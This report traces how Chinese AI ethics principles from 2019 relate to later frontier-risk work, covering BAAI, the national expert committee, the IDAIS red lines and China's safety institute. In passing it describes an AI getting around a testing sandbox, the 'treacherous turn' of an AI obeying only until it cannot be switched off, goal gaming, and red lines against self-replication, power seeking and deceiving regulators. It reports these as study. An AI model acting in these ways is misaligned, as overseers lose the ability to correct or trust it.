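# From AI ethics principles to frontier risk in Chinese governance research, 2019 to 2026

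## China's AI policy bodies and the two agendas, ethics and frontier risk

In 2019 Chinese research bodies began to publish principles for developing and using artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) issued one set, the Beijing AI Principles. The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the "national expert committee"), which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had set up that year, issued another. These principles mostly concerned fairness, privacy and responsibility. After 2023 Chinese scientists, policy scholars and officials paid much more attention to *frontier risk*, meaning severe risk from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, chiefly weapons or cyber misuse and loss of control. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Catastrophic risk* is the usual term when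 the harm could be very large and hard to reverse, up to human extinction.

The ethics work may have had little to do with the later turn to frontier risk. The release of ChatGPT, an international summit on AI safety and considerable alarm among foreign scientists all came in between, and any of these might explain it.

### The 2017 plan

Official interest in AI ethics goes back at least to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It is mainly an industrial plan, meant to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. But each of its three stages also has ethics targets. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the 2020 target is a first set of ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025 China was to have a first set of laws and ethical norms,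 along with the ability to assess and control AI security, and by 2030 a more comprehensive system.

The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, assessments of AI's potential hazards and benefits, and international study of shared problems such as "robot alienation". It also put the office for carrying out the plan inside MOST, which largely explains why ethics became MOST's subject.

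Officials treated ethics and safety together from the start, since the 2025 target includes both in a single line. The drafters already wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" two years before the 2019 principles, so the ethics bodies did not introduce the word "controllable", even where it appears in later safety documents.

### Three strands of early governance

In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022), Matt Sheehan sorted the Chinese initiatives of the previous six months into three approaches, each with its own sponsor. Sheehan follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

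The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote rules for online algorithms because it was concerned with public opinion. A draft from August 2021 contained thirty rules for the software that picks what users see in news and video apps, including duties to spread "positive energy" and to explain algorithmic decisions that harm users.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), worked on testing. In July 2021 it published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a laboratory of the retailer JD, and in November it issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems. Its partner in certification was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body.

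The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) took on the ethics agenda. In guidelines published in July 2021, it asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees on technology ethics. Two months later, the national expert committee issued ethical norms.

Sheehan thought that the CAC had the most mature approach of the three and the most bureaucratic weight. MOST's approach was the lightest, because it left companies and researchers to supervise themselves while the rest of the government was becoming more hands-on with technology firms. Ethics ideas could still be added to a regulator's document. The CAC's three-year road map for algorithms, which eight other bodies co-signed, refers to trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees, and Sheehan suspected that the other two camps had asked for these references.

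The roles of these bodies have since changed. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, gives an updated account but warns that parts of it are informed speculation. The CAC is still the lead regulator. After ChatGPT, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but never announced this. MOST, by contrast, now has a largely indirect role in AI regulation. A 2023 reorganisation made it the office of a Communist Party commission on science and technology, and it now concentrates on strategy and research funding. Although MOST had first pushed for *ethics review*, the approval of a research project by an ethics committee before it starts, MIIT took the lead on the final rules.

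The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which sponsored the ethics work, was losing influence over domestic rule-making just as frontier risk was gaining attention. If the ethics work influenced the turn to frontier risk, it probably did so more through its people and phrases than through the ministry's own power.

### Advisers and standards committees

Individual people and phrases can have considerable influence in this system. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. In the first, a change in the world creates a problem. In the second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology define what kind of problem it is. In the third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions, and in the fourth, ministries turn some of the results into rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and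 most of the activity on AI had taken place in the third and fourth. Xi set a direction, but Sheehan found no sign that he was managing the details. A later paper in the series, from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), describes a similar group of mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies.

Tencent, the internet company, disliked the politically loaded word "deepfakes" and promoted "deep synthesis" instead. The term caught on, and the CAC used it in the title of a 2022 regulation.

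Executives dominate AI policy debates in the United States, while in China professors tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas and notes that many of them advise senior Party leaders. However, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, much of the intense scholarly debate on AI governance seems to have limited influence on policy, and the CAC has not rushed to write new binding law. The CAC works through a standards committee instead.

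TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, operates under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. Its best-known AI text is a framework of risks that includes loss of control. TC260 brought in specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to help draft the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Advisers who can't influence policy through the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) may still be able to do so through TC260.

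### Ethics norms and binding rules

*Ethics norms* are published statements of how people should develop and use AI, usually without penalties for breach. Sheehan calls the 2021 norms "soft law". A binding regulation creates duties. Under the CAC's rules, for instance, providers have to enter certain algorithms in a government registry and complete a security self-assessment. The main early documents divide like this:

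| Date | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Governance Principles for New Generation AI | National expert committee | Ethics norms |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | National expert committee | Ethics norms |
| December 2021 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT and two other bodies | Binding |
| March 2022 | Opinions on the ethical governance of science and technology | Party Central Committee and State Council, from a MOST draft | High-level guidance |
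| November 2022 | Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | Binding |
| July 2023 | Measures on generative AI | CAC with other bodies | Binding |

The Ministry of Science and Technology signed neither of the first two binding regulations. Technical standards fall somewhere between binding and non-binding rules, because a company has to meet the Cyberspace Administration of China's standards before it can legally launch a model in China.

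In June 2023, the State Council announced work on a general AI law. China still had none in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on government plans to speed up comprehensive legislation. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, also promised safety standards and ethics guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, again pairing the two subjects nine years after the plan.

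### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, explains that safety concerns human control over AI, while security concerns matters such as content control and cybersecurity. Translators often use both words, as in the "safe/secure" of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the national expert committee's principles. The "security self-assessment" in the CAC's algorithm registry is also an *anquan* assessment, and its purpose was largely to keep politically sensitive content from spreading.

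How much this matters is disputed. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading Western worries into Chinese texts. Its main evidence is a CAC standard from March 2025 that requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. This is a fair reading of the standard, which companies had to comply with, but it does not settle what *anquan* means elsewhere. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the clause appeared near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while generative AI content came up in a different section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but could not say which. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international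 relations, and a *People's Daily* commentary mentioned "frontier safety technology".

The word alone is therefore poor evidence of concern about frontier risk. The surrounding text has to name the hazard.

### What each agenda covers

The 2019 principles from the national expert committee illustrate the ethics agenda. On fairness, the committee wanted developers to remove bias from data collection and algorithm design. On privacy, it wanted people to be able to withdraw permission to use their data. On responsibility, it asked for an accountability system that separates the duties of developers, users and beneficiaries. This agenda addressed harms that existing systems were causing. The standard Chinese example is food delivery, where journalists and academics documented how scheduling algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work. The CAC added protections for such workers to its 2021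 regulation.

The frontier agenda deals with more capable systems and larger harms, including weapons misuse, cyberattack and loss of control. Chinese researchers built SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a language model will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports both this warning and a small, real control failure in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

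The two agendas overlap. The last of the 2019 ethics principles includes a call to study "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which is a frontier-risk concern. Frontier-risk research also covers ethics topics. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, divides frontier risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. The systemic risks include child protection, employment and education, and an ethics committee in 2019 would have considered most of them part of its work.

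### Three explanations and what they predict

The ethics institutions may have made the shift to frontier risk easier. They had already brought people together, held meetings and agreed on phrases, all of which advocates of frontier safety could use. If so, the same people, venues and wording should reappear in work on frontier risk before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or at least before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. After that, anyone could have picked up the subject from abroad.

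Repeated wording is some evidence that the two agendas are connected. The 2021 norms call for keeping AI "always under human control", which Sheehan regards as the first hint of frontier safety in Chinese policy. Nearly the same words appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023, and he used them again in Shanghai in July 2026. The phrase is a better marker of frontier safety than "controllable", which appeared in the 2017 plan and in a 2018 speech by Xi, where the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Overlap in people is harder to interpret, because a professor eminent enough for a ministry's ethics committee in 2019 might well have been invited to a safety dialogue in 2023 even if the two agendas were unrelated.

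The ethics institutions may also have *channelled* the turn to frontier risk, so that it took on the forms that ethics work already had. If so, frontier risk should appear under the heading of ethics in voluntary pledges, advisory documents and ethics reviews. The use of voluntary measures is weak evidence by itself. Singer and colleagues describe a leadership that by 2023 wanted faster AI development to revive the economy, and such a government would prefer voluntary measures whatever its ethics committees had done. Foreign companies were making voluntary safety commitments too. An ethics label is stronger evidence, because a wish to spare industry would not produce one. The CAC's joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are evidence against channelling, because regulators wrote them and they treat "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

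Alternatively, the ethics institutions may have mattered little. Uptake of frontier risk should then follow outside events and be just as strong in bodies that had never worked on ethics. Singer and colleagues also provide some support for this view. They trace the origins of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes to Bletchley, and they think the government backed it mainly to have a part in global discussions. Some computer scientists also took up frontier risk early. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a technical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could improve itself beyond human abilities, with catastrophe as the default result unless people took countermeasures. Early work on frontier risk is therefore not by itself evidence of the ethics bodies' influence.

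The ethics institutions could have both eased and channelled work on frontier risk. A committee that raised human control in 2021, in a document without penalties, could have given the subject an early start and a soft form. Evidence that outside events prompted this work would not settle whether the institutions mattered, because in Sheehan's funnel most rules begin with an outside shock, and existing advisers and institutions still affect the outcome. Comparing these institutions with bodies that had no ethics history is a harder test of their influence. If those bodies took up frontier risk as early and as seriously, the ethics history probably added little, although a new body can recruit people from an old one.

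## The Beijing AI Principles and the academy that issued them

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, a few weeks before the national expert committee published its own set. In March 2024 the academy co-hosted a meeting at which Chinese and foreign scientists called for bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The link between ethics work and frontier risk is weaker than this sequence suggests, even though the academy had a hand in both documents.

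### The fifteen principles

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, led the drafting. The official page for the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) lists endorsements from Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology) and AITISA, an industry league separate from the AIIA. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), mentions Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of the league, so the companies' support seems to have come through it.

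Seven of the principles concern research and development. Under these principles, AI should benefit society and nature, and respect people's privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. Developers should think about the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and take concrete steps to reduce the risks. They should make systems as fair, transparent and auditable as they can, serve people whom AI applications tend to neglect, and share open platforms so that no company monopolises data.

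One of the seven, "Control Risks", calls for continuous work on the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, counts "controllability" among the parts of the text that bear on the most severe risks. This reading is generous, because the drafters put the word beside "reliability" and explained the whole list in terms of the security of data, the system and its surroundings, which are also ordinary requirements for industrial machines.

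Three principles cover the use of AI. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended. People affected by a system should be able to give informed consent, and to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens. They should also get education and training to help them adapt, both emotionally and technically.

The last five principles are about governance. The drafters advised caution with applications that could eliminate many jobs, and encouraged cooperation across disciplines, sectors and borders, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race". They wanted governments and others to revise rules as the technology changes, without holding back its proper use, and to write more detailed guidelines for particular fields. The fifteenth is "Long-term Planning".

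### The clause on AGI and superintelligence

The two-sentence principle "Long-term Planning" encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends a person's own thinking. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The principle also suggests "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

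Translation is less of a problem here than with *anquan*. Elmgren and Guest point out that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest idea. But BAAI's English version uses "Artificial General Intelligence" and mentions superintelligence right after it, so the drafters clearly had very advanced systems in mind.

In this clause, the Beijing AI Principles asked only for research and planning, and strategic designs were only something to "consider". The clause did not specify who should do or fund the research, although other parts of the document address developers or users directly. It set no capability level at which a developer would have to stop, run a test or notify the authorities, and it made no one responsible for checking. It also did not describe the risks, such as loss of control.

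Most of the document is like this, since BAAI offered it as an initiative and attached no penalties. The clause differs from the rest in its subject. The preamble lists long-term planning as one of the document's five topics, on a par with research, development, use and governance, so the drafters may have cared about it more than its place at the end implies.

### How observers read it in 2019

TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, published one of the more careful early readings. It called the text the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. Because MOST backs BAAI, TechNode guessed that the ministry had very likely approved the text. It dated the release to 28 May, but Xinhua had already reported it on 26 May.

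TechNode found the Beijing principles bland on the surface but thought they moved the international discussion forward. It compared them with the document that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released on 22 May, which consisted of five principles and five suggestions to governments, each a single sentence. TechNode thought the Beijing text had more substance because its drafters treated research, use and governance separately and even acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

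TechNode mainly complained that the document gave no concrete steps for putting its principles into practice. It also found the principles hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was running mass surveillance systems aimed at particular ethnic groups and state-funded researchers were publishing models that identify ethnicity. This second complaint concerns the ethics half of the document, on privacy and rights, and has little bearing on the AGI clause.

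Xinhua's English report covers privacy, inclusion, employment and developers' duty to control risks, but does not mention AGI. It quotes Zeng, whom it calls a BAAI director, as saying that the principles showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". TechNode noticed the same intention. Baidu and Tencent had mostly explained their AI ethics in Chinese to Chinese audiences, while BAAI published in English. This wish for foreign contact matches the academy's later safety work more closely than anything else in the 2019 release.

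### Safety research inside the academy

The Beijing city government and MOST fund BAAI, whose main business is advanced AI research, including large models. Ethics seems to have been part of its remit from the beginning. Elmgren and Guest trace the academy to a "Zhiyuan Plan" of the city and the ministry, which called for a joint laboratory to work on "core basic ethics questions" among other things. BAAI's first follow-up to the Principles came later in 2019, when it and a company called RealAI coordinated a declaration on the responsibilities of the AI industry. The declaration, which was also voluntary, called for companies to work with each other, government and civil society.

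Wen Gao's 2021 paper on self-improving AGI, co-authored by Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean and later its chairman, is the best candidate for the "continuous research" that the fifteenth principle calls for. Elmgren and Guest rank it among the most detailed academic papers in Chinese on how very capable AI might escape human control. The paper argues that it is hard to give such a system the right goal. For example, an AI that is supposed to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles without making them any happier. The paper also discusses the "treacherous turn", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system does what people want only until they can no longer switch it off.

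Their remedies include standard development procedures, international cooperation, evolutionary algorithms that would give AGI human values, and systems that are easier to interpret, partly because they imitate the human brain more closely. Some of these are research ambitions more than safeguards. They also repeatedly connect the problem of control with an AI system becoming conscious, though many Western researchers on loss of control think an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

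The paper shows that the head of BAAI took the risk seriously before ChatGPT's release. It is weaker evidence about BAAI itself, because Huang did not list the academy as an affiliation and Gao ran a different laboratory.

The academy's open-source platform for evaluating large models, FlagEval, mostly measures what models can do, but has a category for "safety and values". Elmgren and Guest found from its documentation that in 2024 some tests in this category checked for output that slandered the Communist Party or hurt the national image. Others checked for help with cyberattacks or crimes, or for leaks of private information. None tested whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control, for example by copying itself to servers outside the developer's reach. Britain's AI safety institute was already building tests of this kind.

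BAAI has also contributed to standards. Its chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, chairs an international working group on evaluating large language models that counts safety as one of four criteria. In October 2023 Huang became a vice-chair of a committee on AI *anquan* at the China Cyberspace Security Association. That committee later published a state-promoted collection of Chinese text, so its name is little evidence that it works on frontier risk. Singer and colleagues mention that BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

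None of this amounts to a large research programme. Elmgren and Guest think BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety has probably been international cooperation.

### The conference from 2023

BAAI gave frontier risk much more room at its annual conference than in its laboratories. Sheehan recounts that in June 2023 the academy held a full-day forum on frontier safety, where some of China's most prominent computer scientists talked with Western colleagues. The conference had a particular focus on "AI risks and ethics", and more than 200 AI scholars and practitioners took part, some of them online, according to *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two other well-known advocates of AI safety, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Among the Chinese participants were Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua dean and winner of the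 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video link. He said China should play a key role in shaping safety guardrails for powerful new systems (Li, *OpenAI CEO*, 2023).

The academy held another safety forum in 2024. Over the two years, speakers discussed scalable oversight and responsible scaling policies. Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI systems' work when it is too complex for them to check unaided. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer tests its models for severe risks and adds protections to match. Both ideas come from research on the most capable systems, and neither has a counterpart in the 2019 principles.

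ChatGPT's release may have prompted BAAI's first forum, which took place five months before the Bletchley Park summit and so can't have been a response to the summit. Sheehan treats the forum as part of a surge of interest in the first half of 2023 that followed ChatGPT's release. The guest list also supports this, since many of the speakers came from the companies and research groups then at the centre of the debate abroad.

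### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that has met five times since October 2023, held its second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The host was the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the California safety research group FAR.AI, and BAAI was the local partner. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a first day of technical and policy discussion that ended in a joint statement. On the second day, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the announcement, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them, and FAR.AI had an incentive as an organiser to report a warm welcome.

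The twenty-four signatories included Hinton, Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, all Turing Award winners; BAAI's leaders; the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying; and Xue Lan, who chaired the national expert committee. *AI Safety in China #13* (2024), a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, highlighted two other signatories, Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, neither of whom had previously voiced major concern about frontier risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

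IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

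The first is the best one to compare with the 2019 clause, because people usually imagine AGI becoming superintelligence through self-improvement.

| | "Long-term Planning", 2019 | "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the sentence | "Continuous research" | "No AI system" |
| Verb | "should be encouraged" | "should be able to" |
| Hazard | "potential risks", with no example | "copy or improve itself" |
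| Exception | None | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Systems covered | Augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | All AI systems; the ban extends to making new ones "of similar or greater abilities" |

The word "should" appears in both columns, so neither sentence creates a duty. In 2019 the drafters wrote about research, while in 2024 the signatories wrote about the AI system and one thing it should not do. "Able" rules out the capability as well as the act, so a developer would have to find out whether a model *could* copy itself even if it had never tried. For power seeking, the signatories only ruled out certain "actions". Because of the word "and", a manager's signature would not be enough if the system then did all of the copying alone. "Improve" is the loosest term, and it might or might not cover a model that writes part of the code for its successor.

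The signatories also proposed measures to address each gap in the 2019 clause. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, although the statement gives no figures. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A country's regulations would have to pass an international audit for the country to have access to global markets. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

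All of this was voluntary. Concordia AI noted that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete measure. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, attended the meeting and signed, but in a discussion published later that month Zhang asked for 10 or 15 per cent of research spending, well short of a third. Concordia AI still thought these were probably Zhang's strongest public remarks on safety so far. Zhang cited the possibility of human extinction, wanted every future model to pass a safety certification, and said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their development costs on safety. FlagEval had no test that BAAI could use to check whether a model could cross the first red line.

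The 2019 principles and the 2024 statement have similar Chinese names: 人工智能北京共识, literally the "AI Beijing Consensus", and 北京AI安全国际共识, the "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". The similarity may be deliberate, but *gongshi* (共识, "consensus") is an ordinary word for a joint statement, and it also translates the 2024 statement's English title. The texts themselves overlap only slightly. Both mention AGI, but the 2024 statement's vocabulary of replication, power seeking and deception comes from international research on loss of control.

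### The June 2024 panel

Three months later the academy's conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. Tegmark's comments led to a discussion of whether China should have its own AI safety institute, like the government bodies that Britain and the United States had set up to study and test advanced models. Several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Singer and colleagues write that before then there had been no immediate indication that China might create one.

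ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute at a conference in July, so that China could join the growing international network. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 as China's answer to the foreign institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, CnAISDA's website listed BAAI as one of eight members.

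BAAI's role here was to host the discussion. Singer and colleagues do not name the panellists who liked the idea or say that any of them spoke for the academy. An American raised the subject, and the model for the institute was British and American. Still, a discussion in Beijing before an audience from China's AI elite was probably very useful to people who wanted such an institute.

### The principles or the laboratory

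BAAI's standing as a laboratory explains most of this. Elmgren and Guest call it a leader in China in developing large models and its conference arguably the most prestigious AI conference in the country. According to a press release carried by Barchart (2026), more than 10,000 people attended in June 2026, and the conference had hosted 14 Turing Award winners over the years. Anyone who wanted to bring foreign and Chinese AI scientists together would have thought of BAAI even if it had never issued an ethics document. Premier Li Qiang visited the academy on 13 March 2024, two days after the red-lines meeting. According to *AI Safety in China #12*, the subject was the importance of AI for future economic development.

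The dialogues also began outside the academy. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* credits the first one to Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell, none of whom led BAAI. People from the academy signed the statements from the first three meetings, but neither FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing meeting nor the red-lines statement mentions the 2019 principles.

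Shanghai AI Laboratory, another government-backed research institution, had no part in the Beijing principles because its founders announced it only in 2020. By late 2024 it had nevertheless done more technical safety work than BAAI, so a laboratory didn't need the principles to take up the subject, though they may have helped BAAI. It produced SALAD-Bench, the test that covers help with weapons, and FLAMES, which measures how well a model's answers fit human values. Elmgren and Guest recommended it to foreign safety institutes as a partner for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, and recommended BAAI for cooperation only.

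The case for the principles rests on those foreign contacts. Shanghai AI Laboratory had few international activities by 2024, while BAAI had been presenting itself to foreigners as a partner on responsible AI since Zeng's remarks in 2019. BAAI later used safety dialogue for the same purpose. In March 2025, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The academy protested that it publishes its research openly and takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It is plausible that the principles made BAAI more familiar to foreign researchers who worried about AGI, and made its leaders more comfortable with the topic, but nobody involved in the 2023 forum or the 2024 meeting appears to have said so.

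The people involved also provide little evidence that the academy's later safety work grew out of the principles. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who led the academy, were its most visible figures in the safety discussions of 2023 and 2024. Zeng, who had led the drafting of the AGI clause, also appears in the organisers' directory for the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but with posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *AI Safety in China #17* reports that Zeng became head of the safety institute the Beijing city government set up in September 2024, with a deputy from CAICT.

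## The national expert committee, its norms, and where its members went

Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on self-improving AGI, both sat on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which had seven members in 2019. The committee issued eight principles on 17 June that year, about three weeks after BAAI released the Beijing principles, and a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021. Two years later, a clause from those norms on keeping AI under human control appeared unchanged in a diplomatic initiative that Xi Jinping introduced. This is the best place to look for any influence of the early ethics work on what China's leaders now say about frontier risk.

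### An advisory body

The committee grew out of the 2017 AI plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) launched a Promotion Office in November 2017 to carry out the plan, with representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents. According to the official notice that accompanied the 2019 principles, this office founded the committee.

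Accounts differ on when the committee was set up. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019, as does the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. DigiChina gives March, citing the committee's chairman. The Promotion Office may have decided to create the committee at its annual work conference on 15 February, with members starting in March, but this is a guess.

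The chairman was Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University and dean of Schwarzman College, its international master's programme. Xue described the committee's job as researching policy recommendations on AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation. The official notice also lists research on law, ethics and social problems. This remit did not allow the committee to make binding rules, inspect companies or punish anyone, so Liu's description of it as "the AI branch of the Chinese government" is a large overstatement.

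The committee had only the standing that MOST gave it. In May 2019 the minister, Wang Zhigang, announced that the committee was drafting principles. In October the vice-minister, Li Meng, spoke at BAAI's annual conference and listed the committee and its principles among the steps MOST had taken to carry out the 2017 plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Li's list also included a major research programme, 15 open innovation platforms built around leading AI companies, and six pilot zones. MOST was presenting governance as one part of a programme to develop the industry.

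The principles were the committee's main task for its first year. It collected suggestions online, held several rounds of expert discussion and asked various parties for comments. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist who was not a member, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

### The eight Governance Principles

Most of the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* resembled other ethics documents of the time. The first principle, harmony and friendliness, makes human well-being the goal of AI development and rules out malicious use. The second, fairness and justice, addresses bias. Inclusivity and sharing covers environmental protection, narrower gaps between regions, help for people who struggle with technology, and opposition to monopolies over data and platforms. Respect for privacy requires limits at each step in handling personal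 information.

The principle that sounds most like AI safety is the fifth, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which DigiChina translates as "secure/safe and controllable". The committee called for systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that people can eventually audit, supervise, trace and trust. It also wanted China to develop the ability to assess and manage AI *anquan*, repeating one of the 2025 targets in the 2017 plan.

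The principle of shared responsibility covers accountability and a duty to tell people about the risks of AI applications. The principle of open collaboration calls for a broadly agreed international governance framework, so long as it respects each country's principles and practices.

The eighth principle is agile governance, which usually means that officials adjust rules as a technology develops instead of fixing a complete set in advance. The committee wanted governance to respect the "natural laws" of AI development, to find and resolve risks promptly without holding back innovation, and to cover the whole life of a product. The sentence that matters most for frontier risk begins, in DigiChina's translation, "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", and then calls for ensuring that AI will always develop in a direction "beneficial to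 society".

The Chinese text is slightly stronger than this English translation. The committee wrote 未来更高级人工智能, literally "future, more advanced AI", so it had in mind systems that did not yet exist. The word DigiChina translates as "society" is *renlei* (人类), which means humankind, so the sentence is consistent with concern about risks to humanity as a whole.

The committee's sentence is still vaguer than the clause on long-term planning in the Beijing AI Principles, which mentions both AGI and superintelligence. Zeng worked on both documents. He may have raised the subject in the committee, and his colleagues may have preferred a blander term. But he was one of seven members, and nothing published about the drafting shows who proposed what. Like BAAI's clause, the committee's sentence doesn't assign the research to anyone or describe any risks.

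Placing more advanced AI under agile governance probably suited everybody, because officials who are supposed to adapt their rules as the technology changes can study it now and regulate it later. At the launch, the members talked about other things. In Liu's report, Xue denied that lax regulation explained the speed of Chinese AI development, Li Renhan of Shanghai University credited cost, efficiency and government support, among other factors, and Zeng contrasted the "human-centric" approach of many companies with China's wish for harmony between people and ecology.

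### The 2021 Ethical Norms

The committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. The document's 25 articles set out six basic requirements for everyone and 18 specific ones for managing AI (which includes government planning and rule-making), research and development, supply, and use. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the first specification on AI ethics from the Chinese government, which had previously issued only high-level principles.

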